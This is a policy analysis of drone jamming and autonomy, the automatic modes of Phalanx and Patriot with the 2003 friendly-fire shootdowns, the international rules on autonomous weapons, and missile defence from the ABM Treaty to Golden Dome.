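- **Purpose.** FlyTrap pulls a drone closer. An attack drone is already trying to close the distance, so a defender would need a pattern that pushes it sideways, and Xie and colleagues did not test that.

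FlyTrap is therefore weak evidence that attacks on perception will soon replace jamming, but decent evidence that some commercial products are vulnerable to them. Decoys are still more practical.

### Did jamming drive drones toward autonomy?

Much of the evidence supports the explanation that attackers built drones that need no radio link because defenders were jamming it, and the jamming did come first. Axe quotes a volunteer who served with an FPV team until early 2025 and came away disillusioned, partly because of jamming, and he credits AI guidance with largely solving that problem. Designers also built features specifically for jammed airspace, such as the VGI-9's cruise control. The fibre-optic drone is the strongest evidence, since it's hard to see why anyone would trail kilometres of glass fibre behind a drone if the radio worked.

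Radio links can also fail without jamming. ISW describes Russian forces using fibre-optic drones to hunt trucks on forest roads that had been safe because trees block radio signals. Jamming is probably the main cause of the switch to fibre, but dense woodland would have given some units a reason to use it even without jamming.

For image guidance, causes other than jamming seem at least as important. CSIS attributes failed strikes to pilots' lack of skill, jamming, hills and buildings that block the signal, and moving targets. As a rough estimate, using the middle of each range of hit rates, a highly skilled pilot without guidance hits about three times as often as most crews (40 against 12.5 per cent), and guidance roughly doubles that again (75 per cent). Measured in ratios, skill alone can therefore achieve more than half of the gain. This somewhat overstates the effect of skill, because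 good pilots are also better at avoiding jammers and may get better drones.

Autonomy also shortens pilot training. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, while manual flying takes many hours of practice. Ukraine is short of soldiers and would want the shorter training even in a war without jamming.

Molfar Intelligence Institute points out that American Tomahawk cruise missiles matched camera images to stored pictures in the 1980s. The technique spread to $400 drones once the computer it needs became cheap enough to lose on every flight. A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a guidance module with a camera and a small computer for about $50 to $100.

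Interceptor drones would need terminal guidance against fast jets even if Russia never jammed them. Drone development also doesn't always move toward autonomy. Russia added a mesh radio link to a drone that had flown without one, because live targeting was worth the risk of jamming. Luftlage's *Networking the Shahed* explains relays mainly as a way to maintain line of sight, which has little to do with jammers.

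Analysts could separate these causes fairly easily with better data. The VGI-9 displays signal quality, so units that save this data could compare guided and unguided drones on flights with a clean signal. If guidance still tripled the hit rate on those flights, jamming would be a minor reason for using it. Analysts could also compare how fast units adopted guidance on heavily and lightly jammed parts of the front. If Russia introduces drones that select their own targets over Kyiv well before it uses them on cities without jammers like Kyiv's, that would be good evidence that the jammers caused the change, though Russia might also choose Kyiv first because it is the most important target.

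On present evidence, jamming probably sped up the mass adoption of image guidance but wasn't necessary for it. The size of the effect is unclear, but a guided drone costs less per hit than even a skilled pilot's drone, so without jamming, mass adoption would probably have come at most a few years later.

### Jamming under the three tests

Kyiv's jammers do very well on the first two tests. Their design makes them unable to attack anything, and their owners use them only against drones over the city. Jammers near the front can also support attacks. ISW describes Russian units striking Ukrainian supply roads with several drones at a time while jamming the Ukrainian drones that might have interfered. The equipment is much the same, so Kyiv's system is defensive because of where and how it is used.

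Neither kind passes the effect test completely. Jamming gives attackers another reason to buy guidance, which works anywhere, including against people who never jammed anyone. A $100 module that fits most FPV drones is easy to export or copy, and Ukraine's purchases fund development that makes the next version cheaper. A purely defensive measure can therefore help spread self-steering attack weapons far beyond the war that produced them.

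Jamming can also remove human control in the last seconds of an attack. While the link works, the pilot of a guided drone can still adjust its course or, on some models, break off if a civilian car drives into view. If a jammer cuts the link after the drone has locked onto its target, the drone continues its attack and nobody can call it back. Existing rules on autonomous weapons deal mainly with whether a human chose the target, and in this case a human did.

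Kyiv still has good reason to keep its jammers on, because they protect people now and Russia is developing self-guided weapons anyway. But it should expect each system to work for only a limited time, and plan for the drones that come after it.

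## Patriot, Phalanx and the exception for automatic self-defence

Small attack drones have only recently begun to finish their dives without a pilot, but some defensive weapons have fired without a human decision for decades, because an incoming missile leaves only seconds to react. The US Navy brought the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship, into service in 1980, and the US Army's Patriot missile system followed a few years later. Most governments accept these weapons, and American policy exempts them from a special review it requires for other autonomous weapons. Some governments want drone defences treated as leniently.

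### How Phalanx and Patriot choose targets

A radar 15 metres above the sea can first detect a missile skimming at 5 metres when it is about 25 km away. The missile arrives 83 seconds later if it flies at 300 metres a second, and 25 seconds later at 1,000 metres a second. The ship fires its longer-range weapons first. The Phalanx gun is effective to roughly 1.5 km, a distance the slower missile covers in five seconds. At 4,500 rounds a minute, the gun can fire at most about 375 rounds in that time.

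Nobody could aim such a gun by hand. Its radar tracks both the missile and the gun's own bullets, and the computer shifts the aim to close the gap between them. The computer picks targets by using a few measurements to check whether an object is approaching, whether its speed falls between set limits, and whether it could still turn and hit the ship. It doesn't check for a friendly identification signal. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, calls such a set of conditions a target profile and points out that every system that finds and strikes targets by itself must have one.

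In automatic mode the Phalanx fires as soon as something matches the profile. In manual mode it recommends firing and a person presses the button. An operator can also order it to hold fire, but five seconds is hardly enough time to notice a mistake, so the decision that matters is the earlier one to switch on automatic mode in a particular place with particular limits.

Leaving Phalanx on standby can be dangerous, and so can activating it. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx was on standby. In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri was practising on a target towed by an American A-6 attack aircraft when the ship's Phalanx shot down the A-6. Both crew members ejected safely.

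Patriot covers a much larger area and has more information. Its software sorts radar tracks by speed, height, course and flight path. For aircraft, it also checks whether the track answers an electronic identification signal and keeps to agreed corridors. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches at whatever it has classified as a threat, and the operator can only intervene by holding fire or by keeping the launchers on standby, which prevents them from firing. Crews have generally used semi-automatic mode against aircraft and automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which cover the last 100 km in 50 seconds when falling at 2 km a second.

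### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft within eleven days.

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw a fast object on their screen, descending towards them and not answering the identification signal. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired one missile in self-defence, killing the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

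The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several causes. The criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were generic and much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats and included too little on spotting false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider air picture that might have shown them the software was wrong. The board also thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. A person approved the launch but had almost no other information with which to check the software's identification.

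On 2 April a battery near Karbala fired two missiles at a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the first version of the American directive on autonomous weapons, describes what happened in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado was shot down, batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but kept their launchers on standby as a safeguard. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, the crew was ordered to make the launchers ready, and the system fired almost at once without anyone having to decide to fire.

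In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It criticised the identification equipment, the poor links between Patriot and other air defences, and an operating procedure that was largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

The board's figures also show why a good classifier can still be dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is one in about 20,000, which sounds excellent. But among the eleven missiles and aircraft that Patriot shot at in these figures, two were friendly, or 18 per cent. Had Iraq fired 900 missiles at the same defences, with the same error rate for aircraft, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent. Automatic fire is therefore most dangerous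 when friendly aircraft are many and attacks are few, which describes most days of most wars. (The true error rate was worse than one in 20,000, because many of those sorties never came within a Patriot's reach.)

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army, concluded that people are poor at watching a reliable machine for weeks and then overruling it within seconds, and he doubted that routine drills would fix this. Human control doesn't guarantee safety either. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but the crew, in the middle of a fight with Iranian boats, believed it was a fighter descending towards them.

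### Ukraine and the Gulf

The clearest case from the Ukraine war is the Azerbaijan Airlines passenger jet that Russian air defences damaged near Grozny on 25 December 2024. The jet crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025 Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian missiles fired during a Ukrainian drone attack had exploded close to the plane.

Ukraine lost an F-16 and its pilot, Oleksii Mes, in August 2024 while he was intercepting Russian missiles and drones. A Ukrainian member of parliament blamed a Ukrainian Patriot, but the military did not confirm this, so it is not an established case of friendly fire.

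US Central Command announced in early March 2026 that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Later press reports blamed a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, which would make this a human error.

None of these governments has said whether an automatic mode was involved. These incidents are good evidence that air defences under mass attack hit the wrong aircraft, but they help little in judging whether automation makes that more likely. The 2003 inquiries remain far more informative because they published the software's classifications.

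### The American exemption

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such a weapon normally needs approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding.

The directive exempts automatic self-defence from that review. The exemption applies when an operator supervises the weapon, its targets are "materiel" (objects rather than people), and its purpose is local defence "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves too little time for a person to decide on each target. The weapon must also protect either a fixed installation with people in it or the crewed ship or vehicle that carries it. Phalanx on a warship meets these conditions. An exempt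 weapon still needs testing, legal review and trained operators, and its design must let commanders exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.

The 2023 revision added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. The older exemptions applied only where there were people to protect. If the US Navy put automatic interceptors on an uncrewed boat, as Wild Hornets has done with its Stings on the MAGURA sea drone, it could probably claim the new exemption even while the boat was on its way to attack a harbour.

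The exemption fits a land-based crew with interceptor drones less well. A city is hardly an installation, and a crew working from a van in a field some distance away isn't providing onboard defence. But most current interceptors don't need this exemption, because the directive treats weapons that attack only operator-selected targets as semi-autonomous and normally exempts those too. Whether the exemption applies becomes a pressing question when an interceptor searches for targets itself.

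As of March, the directive had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June a presidential memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That deadline has passed, but the Pentagon's directives website still carries the 2023 text, so the exemption appears to remain in force.

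For the pending update, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends only tightening the existing categories, because people routinely confuse them. CSIS wants the definition to cover software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. That would matter a great deal for drone defence. An interceptor that hits only the targets it is given looks semi-autonomous by itself, but if a command program assigns those targets, the whole network is doing what Patriot does in automatic mode.

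*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on speeding up approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Speed is a reasonable aim, since slow procurement lost Ukraine its lead over the Geran-4. But hurried programmes tend to cut testing, and testing under realistic conditions should find problems like the overly broad classification criteria of 2003.

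### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty with two main limits on autonomous weapons. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asks governments to ban those that target people and to restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships.

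The second limit rests on how targets can change over time. A bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target in the morning, but by the time an autonomous weapon strikes, it may be taking children to school. The same reasoning favours automatic defence, because incoming munitions do not change in this way and are about as clear a case of a military object as exists.

Neither of the ICRC's limits would have saved the crews of the Tornado and the Hornet. Patriot's profile described missiles, and both aircraft matched it. The ban on targeting people would not help the occupants of a plane either, because the profile describes the aircraft rather than the people inside. The limits address what a weapon is meant to hit, so they need separate rules on how reliably it recognises its targets. The ICRC asks governments to keep such rules in the text, including requirements for realistic testing and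 adequate predictability.

### Defensive systems in the UN drafts

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since agreeing a mandate in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026 a group of governmental experts led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch drafted the "rolling text", a set of elements for a possible agreement.

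The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers any combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. It has no exemption for defence, though it leaves open the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later. It bans the systems it covers only if they can't comply with the laws of war. Otherwise, it calls on governments to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, to make sure someone can switch the weapon off in time, and to keep it within a defined perimeter.

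Phalanx in automatic mode would meet most of these conditions without changes. A missile is not a civilian target, the gun's range sets the perimeter, and the captain can switch it off. A defensive exemption would therefore lift few restrictions on its owner.

Several governments still wanted an exception for automatic self-defence, or something like it. At the experts' final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, Czechia asked that the text not automatically cover air and missile defence, active protection for vehicles and similar systems that work under strict time limits. Spain's delegate mentioned an Indian proposal to replace "can" with "designed to", which would have made a weapon's purpose decisive. Ireland called the change a loophole, and Mexico said such wording would exclude a whole range of weapons. These statements come from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts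 on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, not an official record. Italy suggested leaving exclusions to later negotiations, according to the United Nations transcript of the session's opening.

The chair settled the question shortly before the group adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript, he said of the characterisation that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", not its purpose or primary function. He said the group had considered proposals based on those criteria and had not adopted them.

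The text has another exclusion that does more for drone defence than the one Czechia wanted. It leaves out a system when the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target or specific group of targets. The chair explained that choosing a class of targets, from which the machine then picks individual ones, isn't enough. So the text would leave out an interceptor whose pilot locks on to a particular Shahed, but it would cover a Patriot in automatic mode or an interceptor sent up to destroy any Shahed it finds. As the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) argues, the ability to select a target without human intervention is the core of the definition.

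Turkey accepted the report but stated for the record that the report creates no new legal obligations and doesn't rule out autonomous functions for self-protection. The group's chair later told a preparatory committee that the group had adopted the report by consensus on 4 September, according to another United Nations transcript.

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 42 states ready to negotiate based on the rolling text. The peace organisation WILPF counted more than 70 by the end of the March 2026 session. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed opening negotiations at the convention's review conference in November.

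On 21 November 2026 the conference decided instead to spend two more years working to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start in 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. No treaty specific to autonomous weapons therefore governs automatic air defence, which is subject to the general laws of war and each government's own rules.

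### Does the exception still make sense?

The argument for treating defensive systems leniently depends on what they target, how small an area they operate in and how little time there is to respond. All three conditions hold for Phalanx, but they hold less well as the exception expands to other weapons.

| | Phalanx, automatic | Patriot, automatic | Interceptor drone, pilot locks on |
|---|---|---|---|
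| What a person decides | When to switch it on | When to switch it on, and whether to stop a launch | Which drone to attack |
| Area within reach | About 7 km² | Up to about 80,000 km² against aircraft | About 2,800 km² |
| Time available | About 5 seconds | Under a minute against a ballistic missile | Nearly 10 minutes for a Geran-2 crossing 30 km |

The areas are circles with radii of 1.5, 160 and 30 km. Patriot's circle is larger than the area it covers in automatic mode, because its range against ballistic missiles is much shorter. Even so, a bounded area is a much weaker limit on a missile that can reach airliners over a neighbouring country than on a gun that protects one ship.

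Lack of time is the strongest argument for automation, but it is also the argument that applies least to drone defence. A sea-skimming missile leaves no time for a person to decide, and intercepting missiles still climbing after launch would leave very little. A Geran-2 drone is much slower. Suppose 60 of them cross one sector within ten minutes and an operator needs 20 seconds to confirm each target. One operator can confirm 30, so two are enough, and they could sit anywhere with a good connection. For slow drones, governments can solve a shortage of operators by training more, although that is a real burden for Ukraine. Jet-powered drones leave less time, but a person can still choose the target when the crew launches an interceptor.

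The American exemption treats saturation attacks as emergencies, but Russia now launches thousands of drones each month, and a rule that permits automatic fire during such attacks would have permitted it over Ukraine every night for months. The risk to friendly aircraft grows with the time a weapon spends in automatic mode. However, the figures from 2003 suggest that the proportion of mistakes falls when most objects in the sky are hostile. Automatic fire is therefore probably safest during the heaviest attacks, and the danger is that tired crews are likely to leave it on during the quiet hours between waves.

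The exemption is harder to apply to mobile interceptors, because it is based on a weapon standing next to something worth protecting at a known place. An interceptor that travels by van, plane or boat has no such place, and its operator can move the defended area forward with the troops. Its targets are also harder to distinguish from crewed aircraft. A Shahed flies about as fast as a light aircraft, and Ukraine hunts Shaheds with light aircraft, so a drone searching for slow propeller-driven targets could find a Ukrainian crew and kill them, even with a small warhead.

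The objection to basing an exemption on purpose is the most serious, because it concerns who decides that a weapon is defensive. An exemption for air defence would cover the S-400, from which Russia fires RM-48Us at Ukrainian cities, and the interceptors that protect its invading troops. The chair's reading avoids this problem because it does not depend on purpose. Governments that want lenient treatment for their defences lose little under it, since the rolling text permits automatic weapons within limits. Czechia's worry about unintended burdens is fair, but governments can address it by keeping the requirements for short-range defence light.

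The narrowest useful exception would therefore list conditions that don't depend on anyone's intentions. It would cover a weapon that fires only at objects matching the profile of a munition in flight, reaches no further than it needs to protect the place or vehicle it is attached to, and returns to manual mode when the attack ends. Phalanx would qualify, and so would the guns that protect tanks from incoming rockets. Patriot would qualify when used against ballistic missiles in airspace closed to friendly aircraft, but roving interceptors that choose their own targets would not.

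Outsiders would struggle to check the last condition, because the switch between the two modes is inside a control van. But these weapons record their engagements, and inquiries into the 2003 shootdowns used those records to establish how the software had classified each aircraft. Governments could agree to keep the records and give them to investigators whenever an automatic defence destroys a civilian or allied aircraft.

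## The ABM Treaty and Golden Dome

In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave nearly all of their territory undefended against each other's nuclear missiles, because both governments had come to think that large defences would make them less safe. The United States left the treaty in 2002 and is now building Golden Dome, a national shield that the treaty would have banned.

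Interceptors for long-range missiles have so far passed the design and use tests more easily than interceptor drones. US interceptors in silos in Alaska and California destroy a warhead in space by colliding with it and would be useless against a city. Their effect on other states depends on how many missiles those states would have left to fire after being attacked.

### How a shield can threaten

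A nuclear-armed state deters attack largely through its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack. Only the missiles that survive that attack can be used to retaliate, and there may be far fewer of them than the state had before.

Suppose country A has 100 interceptors and country B has 1,000 warheads. A fires two interceptors at each incoming warhead, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting. Both interceptors miss 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

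A has enough interceptors to engage 50 warheads. If B launches all 1,000 of its warheads, four or five of the 50 that A engages get through, along with the 950 it can't engage, so about 955 arrive. If A strikes first and leaves B with 50 warheads, A can engage all of them when B retaliates, and only four or five arrive.

The shield destroys about 45 warheads in either case, which is 5 per cent of an all-out attack but 91 per cent of the weakened retaliation. A thin defence therefore matters most to a country that strikes first.

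Striking first would still be a terrible gamble for A. The chance of stopping all 50 warheads is 0.91 to the power of 50, or just under 1 per cent, so A would almost certainly lose a city if B aimed at cities. The shield does harm mainly by prompting B to secure its ability to retaliate. Without the shield, all 50 warheads would have arrived, and B has several ways to bring the number that get through back up towards 50.

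| What B does | Warheads that arrive after A's first strike | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 or 5 | The threat of retaliation is weaker |
| Builds 910 more warheads, 5 per cent of which also survive | 50 | A may build more too |
| Moves missiles to submarines and trucks, so that 95 warheads survive | 50 | Slow and expensive |
| Adds one convincing decoy per warhead | 15 | A may learn to tell them apart |
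| Launches everything on warning of an attack | 955 | A false alarm could start a nuclear war |

The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025) uses the standard terms "crisis stability" and "arms race stability" for what B's choices put at risk. Launching on warning damages crisis stability, which means that neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. The 910 extra warheads damage arms race stability, which means that neither side has an incentive to build up.

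The illustration overstates how well the shield would work. Russia keeps missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, so a first strike would probably leave it more than 5 per cent of its warheads. The 70 per cent hit rate is also generous. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) write that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seven decades, and that no American system has yet been shown to be capable of stopping even one long-range missile or warhead in the conditions of a nuclear attack. Interceptors also tend to miss together, because a decoy that fools one will probably fool the next.

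### The first defences and the 1972 treaty

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow. The United States meanwhile developed multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. The Minuteman III, in service from 1970, carried three warheads, so a defence firing two interceptors at each warhead would use six against one missile.

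The Moscow defence gave American officials a good public justification for MIRVs, but it was probably only one of several causes. Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975) also stresses the available technology and the interests of the armed services. The Pentagon had capped the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles, and extra warheads let the Air Force cover more targets under the cap. Both countries also continued their MIRV programmes after the treaty had removed most of the threat from defences. The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s, and its strategic arsenal roughly quadrupled between 1972 and 1990.

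Soviet leaders did not at first accept that defences were a problem. Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton, in CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, recall that Premier Alexei Kosygin argued in 1967 that missile defence was more moral than offensive nuclear weapons. But the Johnson and Nixon administrations had concluded that a defence against a large Soviet attack was infeasible and that it would be better to negotiate. Cost also favoured negotiation. Facini and Stewart (2025) write in *We Might Regret Golden Dome’s Greatest Ambition* that strategists understood by the end of the 1960s that an attacker could overcome even a fairly good defence with numbers. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2.

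The treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. These were the places where a defence would do least harm to the other side's deterrent. Defending silos helps missiles survive a first strike, and defending the capital helps leaders survive to order retaliation. In the illustration, suppose B also had 100 interceptors around its silos, and they destroyed 45 warheads that would each have destroyed one of B's. B would then have 95 warheads left, and about 50 would get past A's shield.

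Several other clauses were meant to keep systems from being converted to other uses. The treaty banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, because a country could move them to cover its whole territory. It also banned giving air-defence missiles the ability to stop strategic missiles. Russia has done roughly the reverse with the S-300, an air-defence missile it has used to strike ground targets. The treaty also required new early-warning radars to be at the edge of the country and face outward, so that they could not guide interceptors over the interior.

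Satellites could check most of this. In 1983 American analysts spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that had been under construction for a few years, and in 1989 Moscow conceded that it broke the treaty. Discovery and admission were slow, but a radar the size of a large building is hard to hide, and no one could convert it overnight.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a layered shield with weapons in space, which he hoped would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The United States never deployed it. Deaile's *Missile Defense Reimagined* attributes this to the Soviet collapse, technology that was decades from being ready, and worries about cost and the ABM Treaty.

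SDI complicated arms control without preventing it. Soviet negotiators tried to make missile cuts conditional on limits to space-based defences, and the 1986 Reykjavik summit broke down over this. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless signed the START I treaty in 1991, while SDI was still running, and cut their arsenals deeply.

In a 2017 study of the Soviet response to SDI, Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disputed the claim by some of Reagan's admirers that the programme exhausted the Soviet economy. He found that Soviet planners soon identified ways to avoid matching SDI, concentrating on better missiles and anti-satellite weapons, and that some of these programmes outlived the Cold War. One of them was a manoeuvring glide vehicle whose descendant, the Avangard, entered Russian service in 2019, 36 years after Reagan's speech. SDI therefore contributed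 to a new Russian weapon even though the United States never built the shield, but later governments had their own reasons for finishing the Avangard.

### The American withdrawal in 2002

President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in June 2002, citing missile threats from states such as North Korea and Iran. The United States then placed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. A day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Both countries had ratified START II, but it never came into force.

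The withdrawal directly triggered that announcement, but Russia had other reasons to leave START II. Its parliament had resisted the treaty for years, partly over NATO's expansion and partly because Russia could not afford enough single-warhead missiles to keep pace with the United States. The 44 US interceptors did not set off a build-up in Russian warheads. Total numbers kept falling, and the two countries signed a new reductions treaty in 2002 and New START in 2010, which capped each at 1,550 deployed warheads.

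Deaile writes that the United States kept its interceptors few and made the number public to avoid threatening major nuclear powers' ability to retaliate. Russia asked for legally binding guarantees and did not get them. Its suspicion that the limits were temporary has turned out to be right. In *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, a Heritage Foundation chapter that favours stronger defences, Peters (2026) recounts that Congress set a policy in 1999 of defending against a "limited" missile attack and later dropped the word "limited".

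China's case is different because its arsenal was much smaller. Peters cites Pentagon estimates of a little over 200 Chinese warheads in 2020, more than 600 in 2024 and more than 1,000 by 2030. The table covers the 44 American interceptors and uses the illustration's assumptions that 5 per cent of warheads survive, two interceptors are fired at each survivor and the hit rate is 70 per cent.

| Chinese warheads | Survive a first strike | Get past 44 interceptors |
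|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | about 1 |
| 600 | 30 | about 10 |
| 1,000 | 50 | about 30 |

This estimate exaggerates the threat to China, since many of its warheads are for shorter-range missiles and the interceptors may succeed much less than 70 per cent of the time. But a defence that the United States built against North Korea could, on paper, have stopped most of a Chinese retaliatory strike in 2020, so a Chinese planner would have had good reason to want more warheads. Other likely causes of China's buildup are American conventional missiles, a possible war over Taiwan and China's ambition to rank as a great power. The public evidence isn't enough to tell how much each one mattered.

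### Russia's new weapons of 2018

In March 2018 Vladimir Putin unveiled new nuclear delivery systems and presented them as an answer to American missile defence. They included the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile meant to fly around defences, and the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids them. Putin announced successful demonstrations of both within three days in October 2025.

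Russia can't have needed these weapons to get past the existing American defence. If it lost 95 per cent of 1,550 warheads, 78 would survive, and 44 interceptors would stop about 20 of them. Facini and Stewart write that Russia justified the weapons explicitly, "if not legitimately", as a way to evade American defences. Prestige and the need to replace ageing Soviet missiles probably mattered too, and the Avangard dated back to SDI.

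Fear of what the defence might become is a better explanation. According to CSIS's *Golden Dome for America*, Putin privately pledged in 2000, before the withdrawal, that Russia would develop countermeasures of a different kind. New weapons take 10 to 20 years to develop, so a government that waits until the defence is finished will respond too late. American missile defence therefore probably affected which weapons Russia chose much more than how many warheads it kept.

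### Golden Dome in December 2026

President Donald Trump ordered the new shield on 27 January 2025 under the name Iron Dome for America. The government renamed it Golden Dome because "Iron Dome" is a trademark of the Israeli system. The White House order, *The Iron Dome for America*, calls for defences against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which include Russia and China. It also calls for large numbers of space-based interceptors to hit missiles as they climb, and for ways to defeat missile attacks "prior to launch".

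That last phrase matters a great deal to the effect test, because defeating missiles before launch reduces B's 1,000 warheads to 50, and the order puts this in the same programme as the shield that would stop the 50. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Iron Dome for America* notes that the order also commits the United States to guaranteeing its own second-strike capability.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, gave the first public account of its stages on 17 September 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the first stage, due by 2028, will link existing systems to defend against attacks by rogue states and "decapitation", a surprise strike on the country's leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, will add newer technology such as lasers. Trump had originally expected the system to be fully operational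 before his term ends in January 2029.

The first stage is fairly close to what the ABM Treaty allowed, because protecting leaders protects the ability to retaliate. The space-based interceptors are much further from it. In August Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed ground tests, which involved sending data from sensors to interceptors and running spacecraft engines, but not hitting a missile. The next milestone requires them to launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space, with flight tests from 2027. Each team that succeeds gets $126 million, and the first gets another $40 million.

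Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over 10 years, or about $18.5 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, put a system matching the order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years, or $60 billion a year. The estimates describe different systems. CBO called its version "one illustrative approach", according to PBS (2026), and Guetlein told lawmakers that outsiders were simply multiplying the cost of older systems. But the Pentagon refused CBO's requests for briefings, so nobody outside the Pentagon can check the lower figure. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators have called for an independent estimate.

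The space layer accounts for about 70 per cent of CBO's estimate of Golden Dome's acquisition costs. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* describes a layer of 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, with nearly 1,600 replaced every year because each lasts only five years. The satellites have to orbit low to reach a missile within the three to five minutes available, and low satellites circle the Earth quickly, so most of them are in the wrong place at any moment.

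This raises the defender's cost-exchange ratio, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an interceptor can travel 800 km in time to reach a missile. A circle of that radius covers 0.4 per cent of the Earth's surface, so about 31 of 7,800 evenly spread satellites would be within reach of one launch site. If each satellite carries one interceptor and two interceptors go after each missile, they can engage 15 missiles launched together. Defending against each additional missile at that site would take about 500 more satellites, or $11 billion at CBO's price. If the missile cost an illustrative $100 million, the ratio would be over 100. The ratio for Ukraine's interceptor drones against a Shahed is 0.17 to 0.48.

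The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' missile defense plan could cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports CBO's conclusion that Russia or China could still overwhelm the system whose cost it estimated.

### China's test in orbit

China has meanwhile tested the same idea, according to The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), which relies on three unnamed people familiar with the test. In late October 2026, they said, a Chinese satellite, Shiyan-33, fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth. Nobody has said publicly whether the projectile hit. The tracking company LeoLabs told Novelly (2026), in *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*, that it saw minor signs of unusual behaviour around that time but could not clearly link them to a weapons test.

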